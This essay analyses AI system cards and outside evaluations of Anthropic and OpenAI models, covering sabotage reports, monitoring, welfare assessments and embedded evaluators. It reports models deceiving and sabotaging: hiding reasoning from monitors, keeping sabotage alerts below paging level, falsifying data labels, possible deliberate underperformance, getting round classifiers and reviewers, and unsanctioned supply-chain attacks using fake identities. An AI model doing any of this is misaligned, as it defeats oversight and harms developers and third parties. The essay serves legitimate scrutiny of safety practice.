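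Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published the sabotage report on 10 February. On the day of release, it wrote in the system card that it had "prepared" the report and would publish it shortly. If so, the two officers who approved the release could have read the report first, but we have only Anthropic's word for this. Anthropic didn't set a deadline, so publishing the report five days later didn't break its promise.

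On 10 February, Anthropic also corrected the wording of the promise in the Opus 4.6 card.

| Where the promise appears | Models that would get a report |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed Claude Opus 4.5's capabilities" |
| Opus 4.6 card, at release | "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" |
| Opus 4.6 card, after the correction | "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" |
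| Anthropic's policy page, 10 February | "all future frontier models clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" |

The correction narrowed the card's wording five days after release, but it restored a limit in the original promise, which covered only frontier models. The release-day wording had accidentally widened the promise to include, for example, a small, cheap model that beat Opus 4.5. Anthropic wrote in its change log that it was making the card accurately mirror the original, but the corrected text still lacks the original's "clearly", a word that lets Anthropic decide that a slightly better model needs no report. Outsiders can see all this only because Anthropic logged the change and kept the earlier card online.

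The promise affected what Anthropic did. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so without the promise it could have skipped the report. Nothing public shows whether the report could have stopped the release. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy made the voluntary practice mandatory.

The finding that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's easily passes the first two tests. It is unfavorable to OpenAI because harder monitoring weakens one of the company's own safeguards. OpenAI measured one part of the problem by telling models to reason in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.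 The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large increase.

An effect on a decision is harder to see. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it respects restrictions more often than Sol does in alignment tests. But when OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks, it judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and a model that writes down less of its reasoning may get fewer flags even if it behaves no better. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 73 flags to 34, because in OpenAI's separate monitoring tests, Astra was easier to judge than Sol when the monitor could see only the model's actions.

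OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It didn't say what the limit is, so readers who compare the next flagship's figures with Astra's won't know whether OpenAI has kept its word.

Other disclosures do less well on the third test.

| Disclosure | Costly? | Specific? | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
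| Opus 4.6 got better at hiding side tasks | Yes | Yes, tested against its predecessor | None; Anthropic says so |
| Opus 5 tried to get round classifiers or network limits in internal use | Somewhat | Under 0.01% of monitored completions | None stated in the summary |
| Astra got about half as many serious flags as Sol | No, it is flattering | 34 against 73 | Supported the release |

A disclosure that didn't change a decision may still be honest, because some findings are too small to matter. The Opus 5 figure is also some evidence of procedure, because Anthropic could produce it only by monitoring how its staff use the model. But 0.01% of ten million completions would be 1,000 incidents, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the true number is closer to 1,000 or to ten.

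### What possible underperformance does to a rule-out

OpenAI concludes in the Astra card that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly on a test. This conclusion is in the voluntary part of the card, but it bears directly on required determinations.

A low score on a dangerous-capability test used to mean that the model lacked the ability or that the testers had failed to bring it out. Testers can deal with the second possibility by trying harder, and a score far below the threshold is reassuring because better prompting probably wouldn't close the gap. Neither extra effort nor a wide margin helps if the model fails on purpose, because it could miss the threshold by any margin.

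How much this weakens a rule-out depends on how likely a capable model is to fail on purpose. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold. The model takes a test that 10% of models above the threshold would fail even when trying, compared with 95% of those below it. If the model fails, the reader's estimate should drop to about 2.6%. If a capable model that would otherwise have passed has a 5% chance of deliberately failing, the estimate after a failure is 3.7%, which is only slightly higher. If that chance is 50%, the estimate is 12.6%, and the test has lost most of its value. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rule-out now also depends on the model having tried.

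Only evidence about the model's behaviour can support that premise, so it has to come largely from the alignment chapter. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind. It found covert underperformance only when it told Astra to underperform, and Astra broke rules less often than Sol in most of its tests. But OpenAI doesn't make this argument in the card's capabilities section, where it is needed. There it warns that its scores are a lower bound and lists reasons such as further prompting, fine-tuning and longer runs, but doesn't mention deliberate underperformance.

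The problem affects only rule-outs. A model can't fake a working exploit, so OpenAI's determination that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity is unaffected. Its rule-outs in biology and AI self-improvement are somewhat weaker than they appear from the scores.

Anthropic looks for underperformance directly, and its cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 each have a section on it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic examined 18 suspicious transcripts from Opus 5 and found no true case. In 16 of them, the model had noticed a way to score more points and declined to use it because that would have been cheating. This is reassuring about the model's motives, but it also means a model can score below its full ability for innocent reasons.

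A model can also affect its own evaluation without underperforming. In the Opus 4.6 card's section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic thought the risk was small. The disclosure is mundane but unusually relevant to procedure, because a reader would otherwise have assumed that the tests were independent of the model.

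Evidence from ordinary work can partly make up for untrustworthy test scores. Staff would notice if a model hid its research ability in tests but used it at work. A model that hid it everywhere would be less useful and less dangerous for as long as it did so. Anthropic's staff surveys, though flawed, have the advantage over benchmarks of drawing on ordinary work.

### What the welfare chapters measure

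Anthropic has expanded its welfare assessments quickly. For Opus 4.5, it scored the model on traits that might be relevant to welfare. For Opus 4.6, it reviewed behaviour in training and, before release, interviewed instances of the model about their welfare, preferences and moral status. It also studied "answer thrashing", in which the model wavered between two answers, and checked whether internal features associated with emotion were active during these episodes. The Claude Mythos Preview card has 39 pages on welfare. *Section 5*, a summary on a personal website, reports that Anthropic does this work for moral reasons and also because a distressed model may be more likely to act against its developer's intentions.

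For Opus 5, Anthropic studied the model's view of its circumstances, its preferences between tasks, the trade-offs it would make for changes to its treatment, and its apparent mood in training and use. Anthropic describes the model's attitude to its situation as stable and mildly positive. Opus 5 most often raised the concern that it can't introspect reliably, so its reports about itself may be wrong. It also gave more weight than earlier models to having some say, for example by being consulted on the development of its successor.

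Opus 5 estimated a 41% chance that it is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. In a companion post, also titled *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that Mythos had put its own chance at 24%. He also reports that Opus 5's estimate fell to 15–35% after Anthropic gave it the draft card and extensive internal documents, which he calls "stacking the deck". A more charitable reading is that the model gave a better answer because it was better informed. Either way, an estimate that can drop by up to 26 points after the model is given more documents is weak evidence about its moral status.

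Welfare findings have had some practical effect. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly because Opus 4 had shown a strong aversion to harmful requests in its welfare assessment. Anthropic also consulted versions of Opus 5 saved during training. In its summary, however, it concludes only that the model's welfare is broadly similar to that of earlier models, and it doesn't connect this finding to any decision about the release.

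It is hard to say whether these chapters hurt Anthropic. Sceptics mock them, and a company that admits its product may have interests invites awkward questions about selling it. But the chapters also suggest that the product might have a mind, which is unlikely to hurt the company's reputation. As evidence of procedure, they show little more than that Anthropic ran the interviews, because no threshold depends on the answers.

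OpenAI's Astra card has chapters on alignment and monitoring but none on the model's welfare. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to publish a welfare assessment in its model cards either. Neither company has promised one, so outsiders can't judge from the absence whether either company followed its framework.

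## Outside testers' findings printed in the card

Developers choose the tests in their own alignment chapters, but they also let outsiders test a model before release, and they print some of the results. How much evidence these passages add to the developer's claims depends on what the developer let the testers see, how much time the testers had and who wrote the summary.

### Access, time and authorship

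The developer decides whom to invite. For Astra, OpenAI reports work by five named organisations and four private firms that it doesn't name.

| Tester | Subject | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body | Behaviour in simulated cyber tests; features that affect monitoring | Included the model's raw reasoning | "Limited" |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six settings | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days | Three days |
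| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Sandboxes without public internet | Not given |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, tasks and refusals | Versions with and without safeguards | Not given |
| Gray Swan, which tests models against attacks | 1,810 attacks hidden in material the model reads | Version with safeguards | Not given |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked an attempt | Not given |

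Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because testing lasted only three days and Astra often showed awareness of being tested. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for this comparison because it did not have access to Sol's reasoning.

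OpenAI summarizes these findings in the third person and doesn't say who drafted the summaries or whether a tester could veto a sentence. In the SecureBio passage, "our production safeguard classifiers" means OpenAI's classifiers, so OpenAI wrote or edited at least that sentence. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and it thanks outside testers for "sharing their results with us". The best sign of a fair summary is a caveat, such as Apollo's, that weakens the developer's message.

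Outside results can also confirm the developer's numbers. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 55.78% on SecureBio's virology test, or 63.11% if refusals count as successes, which implies that the model refused about 7% of the questions. Without those questions, its score is about 60%. SecureBio ran the test itself, also left out refusals, and got 57.8%. The test has 322 questions, so chance could easily explain the difference.

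OpenAI reports no outside tests of Astra for AI self-improvement, the one category in which it found the model below High. An independent result would have been most useful there.

### When the outside result is weaker

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included attacks using previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw would let someone read and change any data in a widely used database system without logging in. Astra also solved nine of ten challenges on CyScenarioBench at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February.

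But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest tier, "Elite". OpenAI's Critical determination is about hardened targets. OpenAI says the determination came from its own investigation, in which its experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system.

| | Irregular | OpenAI's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges | One browser, one operating system |
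| Internet | No public access | Web access |
| Agents | Not given | Up to 64 subagents |
| Time allowed | Not given | At least 41 hours for the browser |
| Fully hardened targets | None broken | Both broken, by OpenAI's account |

Irregular's result is compatible with OpenAI's. Astra needed 29 hours to break the first version of the browser, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI doesn't report how long Irregular's attempts ran or how much computing power they used, so readers can't tell whether the targets were too hard or the attempts too short. Seven challenges are also a small sample. If Astra had an independent one in five chance of solving each Elite challenge, it would still fail all seven about 21% of the time.

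One real exploit shows that a model can do something even if other people's attempts fail, but those failures limit how far the claim goes. Based on both results, Astra can probably break some hardened targets if it has many hours and a team of subagents, but there is little evidence that it can do so routinely. OpenAI's case is therefore weakest on the word "many" in its definition of Critical.

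If OpenAI had instead rated Astra below Critical and Irregular had then broken several hardened systems with it, Irregular's result would have outweighed OpenAI's.

Some doubt remains about the Critical finding because OpenAI's staff ran the decisive tests and withheld the names of the products. The staff only supervised for safety and checked the results, and they gave Astra no ideas or directions. OpenAI also sent its findings to the software's maintainers, who could confirm them. If the maintainers publish details after fixing the flaws, outsiders may be able to check OpenAI's account.

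### UK AISI's work in the card

UK AISI contributed two sets of tests to the Astra card. In the first, on monitoring, it found that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI had measured a large increase too.

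OpenAI usually gives outside users summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. UK AISI had planned to monitor its own cyber tests by reading these summaries, but found that up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

However, UK AISI had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It warned that the mathematics result might be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. Its findings therefore support OpenAI's statement that monitoring has become harder. OpenAI relied on its own evidence to judge that Astra is safe to release anyway because it respects restrictions more often, and UK AISI's findings don't support that judgement.

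The second set of tests checked whether Astra would attack systems outside the challenge it was given. UK AISI set it difficult cybersecurity challenges in which it seemed to have internet access by accident. Some runs ended in supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra wrote such code for an open-source project, created fake identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions beforehand to win their trust. Other AI models simulated everything, so nobody was harmed.

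Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

In July, agents in one of UK AISI's routine cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says UK AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers and allowed live internet access so that the agents would work more like human attackers. UK AISI identified 19 events, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. It told GitHub, the platform the agents had used, and helped remove what the agents had left there.

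A simulated internet prevents such harm, but the model may notice that it is simulated. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the result would be much less worrying. UK AISI pointed out that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated, so the same belief could lead Astra to do real damage. When OpenAI published the card, UK AISI was still running experiments to settle this.

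### The card compared with the tester's own publications

On 28 September, 25 days after the card came out, UK AISI published the post *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. Its main finding was that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

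The card has no figure for Sol on this test, though it says at the start that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". Someone who read only the card would learn that Astra sometimes attacks outside targets, but not that it did so on this test over four times as often as Sol, its predecessor.

UK AISI may not have finished the comparison by 3 September, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI hid it. The 12% in the card and the 29.2% in the later report can't both describe the same set of runs, so UK AISI may have changed the test or counted differently. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol may reflect skill, since a weaker model could attempt an attack and fail to complete it. OpenAI also printed the unflattering description of what Astra did, when a company that wanted to hide the result could have asked for a vaguer one.

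OpenAI handled the finding less well elsewhere. It left the supply-chain attacks out of the seven-point overview at the start of the card. Socket, a security company, says in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement also left out outside findings that appear in the card. OpenAI revised the card on 29 September, the day after UK AISI published its post, but the change log lists only the new appendix on dots.

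Anthropic's cards raise similar questions. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and published its own post in November 2025, the month Anthropic released the model. The full report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), followed in April 2026. It describes scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. UK AISI also tested GPT-5 on the same scenarios, but the comparison was uneven because the testers had the full reasoning of the Claude models and not of GPT-5.

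In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. UK AISI used tests it had already documented, so readers can also look up this method in the April report.

For Claude Opus 5, readers have less to compare. According to its contents list, the card has about two pages on UK AISI's cyber tests and about three on UK AISI's alignment tests. UK AISI's blog has posts on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but none on Opus 5. The blog also has an October post on why Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during the July incident. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card in June, so readers of the original card alone would have missed this.

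### METR's reviews of the argument

UK AISI and Irregular tested a model and left the developer to decide what the results meant for its framework. METR has gone further with Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. Anthropic argues in them that its models are unlikely to undermine the company from within, and METR assesses that argument, including whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

A tester might give a model 100 opportunities for sabotage and find that it takes none. A reviewer can then ask whether the model might have recognised the test, whether the company's monitoring covers the most dangerous kinds of sabotage, and whether the conclusion would still hold if one premise were wrong. Answering these questions usually requires information that the company doesn't publish.

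A review can find fault with a conclusion even if every number is correct. METR's November review of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered automated research rather than sabotage, questioned whether the models were really below the threshold. More benchmarks might not have raised that doubt, because it depended partly on how to apply Anthropic's definition.

Reviews have two main weaknesses. They are slow, and this one came about three months after the report, too late to influence the releases it covered. The reviewer also depends on the company for information, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to pick a friendly one.

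OpenAI reports no review of this kind for Astra. A reviewer could have examined OpenAI's argument that better alignment makes up for weaker monitoring. UK AISI took no position on that question.

### Outside results as evidence of procedure

Outside testers can confirm that a test took place and what the result was. Irregular knows whether Astra solved 86 challenges, so OpenAI has a strong reason to print the correct number. The testers can say much less about whether OpenAI followed its framework, because they observed the model rather than the company.

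UK AISI's experiments were still running when OpenAI published the card, so the Safety Advisory Group and leadership must have approved the release without the final results. UK AISI's findings don't show whether the group discussed the preliminary results, asked for more time or recommended extra safeguards because of them. UK AISI's passage could have read the same whether OpenAI weighed those results carefully or added them to the card after making its decision.

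## What a card's format leaves unverifiable

Outsiders cannot confirm five facts about the company's conduct from a system card, even a very long one that includes outside results: the order of events, how much effort the company spent on elicitation, which tests it ran but didn't report, what safeguards it used during training and internal use, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. The Astra card has gaps on all five.

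### Order, effort, omitted tests and versions

In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that its internal safeguards report "informed" the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's determination, which implies that the report came first. It doesn't say when it chose 3 September for the launch, so readers can't tell from the card whether it fixed that date before the report was finished, as employees said it had done with GPT-4o.

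The order also matters for thresholds. OpenAI is supposed to set indicative thresholds in advance, but it doesn't say whether it set those for its three new biology tests before it saw Astra's scores. It says it was working on replacing two older tests before it began testing Astra, but that doesn't show when it set the thresholds for the new ones. Astra missed all three thresholds by a wide margin, so there is no particular reason for suspicion. Readers will know that the thresholds came first for the next flagship unless OpenAI changes them, which it expects to do.

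Elicitation effort is hardest to judge when a result looks odd. In the protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, OpenAI reports 0.0% for both Astra and a variant trained to refuse almost nothing, but 7.6% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Each problem has five candidate proteins, only one of which binds, and the model isn't told how many do. If only an exactly right answer counts, naming one candidate at random would score about 20%. Astra's zero may mean only that it kept naming several candidates, which testers could have discovered by trying a few different prompts. It could also mean that Astra failed on purpose. Readers can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't describe what its testers tried.

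The most useful missing number would be how much scores rose between the testers' first and last attempts. If scores were still rising when testing stopped, the final score is a poor estimate of what a determined user could achieve. It is a much better estimate if scores had been flat for a week.

Readers also can't see tests that a company ran and left out. In its August card for the updated GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed VulnLMP as its cyber test for the Critical threshold but gave no result. In September it retired the test. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI ran VulnLMP on the August models, which the company judged to be below Critical.

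An invented example shows how much omissions could matter. Suppose a model is above a threshold and has a 60% chance of passing each of several independent tests. If the company runs three tests and publishes them all, there is a 6% chance that the card shows three failures and no passes. If it runs six and publishes only three, the chance that it can produce such a card rises to 46%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, and it did the opposite when it published Astra's results on the two retired biology tests one last time. But a reader can only notice an omission if the test appeared in an earlier card.

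Finally, outsiders can't confirm that the company tested the version it released. Some outside testers used near-final and pre-release versions of Astra. These were probably almost identical to the released model, but late training can change a model's abilities in ways the company didn't intend, as it did with GPT-5-Codex.

OpenAI notes that the scores its system cards give for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch. A company could identify the version it tested by including a cryptographic fingerprint in each card. This is a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight does. An evaluator inside the company could then check whether the released version is the one that was tested, but users, who never see the weights, would still have to trust the evaluator.

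### Safeguards during internal use

Outsiders can at least compare a model's release date with the dates of other announcements, but internal use has no public date. The Astra card omits when OpenAI staff first used the model and how many of them had access.

A model has its abilities before its developer recognises them. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Outsiders cannot tell how long Astra had been running with weaker protections by then, or whether it was already Critical at the time.

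The card is clearer than OpenAI's earlier documents about whether the framework's safeguard requirement applies. OpenAI writes that "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously", its framework requires safeguards even for internal deployment. When OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it said that both of these conditions must hold for the requirement to apply. The requirement therefore clearly applies to Astra, and the remaining question is whether OpenAI met it.

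OpenAI gives only a short account of what it did. It says it tightened controls on training and testing after the attack on Hugging Face, and tightened them again once it thought Astra might be Critical.

| What OpenAI says it did | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened controls after judging that Astra might be Critical | It announced that judgement on 7 August | When each control took effect |
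| Paused workloads that did not comply until they did | OpenAI's own figures show a 59.2% fall in computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models | Which workloads stopped, who judged compliance, whether anyone got an exemption |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | Tests of the monitor in the card | Whether the coverage is complete and how fast staff respond |
| Required a model to pass alignment tests before internal use | Nothing | The pass mark, and whether any version failed |
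| Restricted Astra's use at first | Nothing | How long this lasted and who had access |

The pause is the best supported of these claims. The figure for computing power also comes from OpenAI, but it is specific, and the researchers whose work stopped would know if it was false. It is also slightly embarrassing for OpenAI, which moved most of the computing power to other models. The alignment tests have much weaker support. A test that blocks internal use is a safeguard only if a model can fail it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any model has.

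A known weakness in the monitoring claim is that OpenAI's internal monitor may not always page the security team about sabotage. The monitor gives each problem a priority, and the highest priority pages the team. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage tasks covertly in a copy of OpenAI's systems, the model had "some success" at keeping the alert below that level. A monitor built for the test, which could read everything Astra did, almost always caught the sabotage, so the evidence is usually there to find. The text doesn't give the failure rate for the monitor that OpenAI uses.

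David Robinson described a failure in which the monitor alerted staff but didn't stop a model in training. This doesn't contradict the Astra card, in which OpenAI says only that the internal system pages people "who can stop workloads as appropriate". "Universal monitoring" doesn't mean that OpenAI would stop any dangerous action in time.

The card also omits the more than 80 losses of control during testing that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI admitted to his office. Nobody can find such a number by testing the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about Hugging Face, where the trouble began much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually test. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment,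 as on the model.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells monitoring tools and wants the access it is arguing for. But the Hugging Face attack supports the conclusion, since the model that drove the attack never had a card.

### Corrections after publication

A card can also be wrong when it is published. On 22 September OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone who quoted the original scores in the 19 days before the correction was quoting wrong numbers.

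No threshold in OpenAI's framework depends on HealthBench, so the error didn't affect any determination. It is still relevant to procedure, because a mistake in setting up a test got through OpenAI's checks before release. OpenAI doesn't explain in the log what the misconfiguration was, how much it changed the scores or whether the company looked for the same mistake in other tests. The current card contains only the new values, so a reader without an old copy can't calculate the size of the error.

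OpenAI handled another change on the same day better. It had updated several alignment tests, and it added the new results in an appendix while leaving the old ones in the main text. One test measures how often a model tries to get round an automatic reviewer that has rejected its action. OpenAI reports a rate of 5% for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one, and no attempts by Astra on either. Readers can see that Astra has the lower rate on both versions and that Sol's rate depends on the version.

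When OpenAI revised the alignment text on 9 September, it also renamed the measure that the GPT-5.6 card called "undermining evaluation validity" to "oversight gaming". The term means that a model acts on its reasoning about being graded or monitored in a way that makes the test result misleading. OpenAI gives the old name, so a careful reader can follow the measure from card to card, but someone searching for it by name could think that OpenAI had dropped it.

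A change log is evidence of care, because a company that didn't mind being wrong would have little reason to recheck its health scores almost three weeks after a launch, and even less to announce the error. A card with no log may be free of errors, or the company may never have looked for any. The Astra card's list of corrections is therefore not in itself a reason to trust it less than an uncorrected card.

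The log also shows that leadership decides with the numbers available at the time. If the same misconfiguration had affected a biology test, OpenAI might have approved the launch based on a wrong score and found out later. A company that corrects a threshold test should therefore state whether it reconsidered its determination. Anthropic kept the earlier version of the Opus 4.6 card online when it issued a corrected one, so readers can judge whether a change matters.

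### Who could supply the missing facts

Several kinds of outside scrutiny could reach what cards leave out. Most are new, and some have not started.

| Instrument | State in late November 2026 | Facts it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party compliance reviews | Mostly a proposal | All five, if the reviewer sees enough |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR began to get access in October | Potentially all five; depends on what the evaluators choose to examine |
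| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Four agreements announced in November | Safeguards in training and internal use; unreported alignment tests |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary pledge from September | None by itself |
| Model reports under the EU's code of practice | In use, but confidential | Elicitation and testing, for the regulator only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Failures during internal use, if they count as incidents |
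| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Possibly the order of events, long afterwards |

### Compliance reviews

A compliance review is the only instrument in the table designed to check whether a company followed its framework. Homewood and colleagues sketch three versions, which differ considerably in what they could establish about the five facts.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
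|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four biggest accounting firms | The same, with a firm that evaluates AI models | The same, with experts in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also monitoring systems, code and other technical records |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
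| Effect of a failure | None | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Facts it could establish | None of the five | Order of events; some omitted tests | All five |

A minimalist review would add almost nothing to a card. An organisation chart shows who is supposed to approve a release, but not whether they approved it before or after the developer set a launch date. Minutes and interviews could show when they approved it. Only technical records would show whether a monitor covered every workload, or which version of a model produced a score.

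Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees also sometimes use interviews to tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. But they warn that staff may censor themselves and that reviewers can become a security risk. One study they cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. For a company whose most valuable asset is its model weights, that is a good reason to control what reviewers can take out of the building, but not to refuse them entry.

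Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by 2025, but neither appears to have published a full one. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't substitute for one, because METR assesses the company's argument, which could be sound or weak whether or not Anthropic had taken every step.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

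Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see this material and report their conclusions. This directly addresses the problem with attested claims, because readers would rely on METR's word and not only on Anthropic's.

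SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size probably meets that test, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a stricter rule that Accenture would probably not meet.

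OpenAI announced its arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task | Which missing fact it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Safeguards during training and internal use |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Safeguards during training |
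| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Alignment tests that OpenAI ran but didn't report |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inside of models during training | None directly; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The nonprofit Transluce has the task that comes closest to checking a card. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will review the "scope and quality" of the tests and report to both OpenAI and the public. Transluce would be well placed to notice if OpenAI had left an unflattering alignment test out of a card.

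Apollo has organised its work around four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed this approach in September, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify specific safety claims and then reporting publicly. It would suit system cards well because an assessor could, for example, use OpenAI's logs to check its statement that it paused non-compliant workloads.

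In the first phase, the four assessors will examine alignment and safeguards. For now, none of them will examine whether OpenAI put enough effort into its biology or self-improvement tests, when leadership fixed a launch date, or whether a released model matches the tested one. OpenAI's rule-outs will therefore rest on the same evidence as before.

Assessors' access is also more limited than an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak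 to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, but the approved list weakens one of the main benefits of having outsiders in the building, that worried staff can approach them without telling a manager.

In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. When a finding depends on OpenAI's attestation, readers are still relying on OpenAI's word. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is a real improvement over a system card. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo considers the right to describe its own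 limits essential to the pilot, and that right makes the scheme considerably more valuable than a private audit.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right about the pledge's wording, since a person who can't read internal messages or speak freely to colleagues doesn't have an employee's access. OpenAI defends the arrangement as a first phase. The first reports have yet to appear.

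### The White House accord

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the accord as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic also links its evaluators to the accord, under which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

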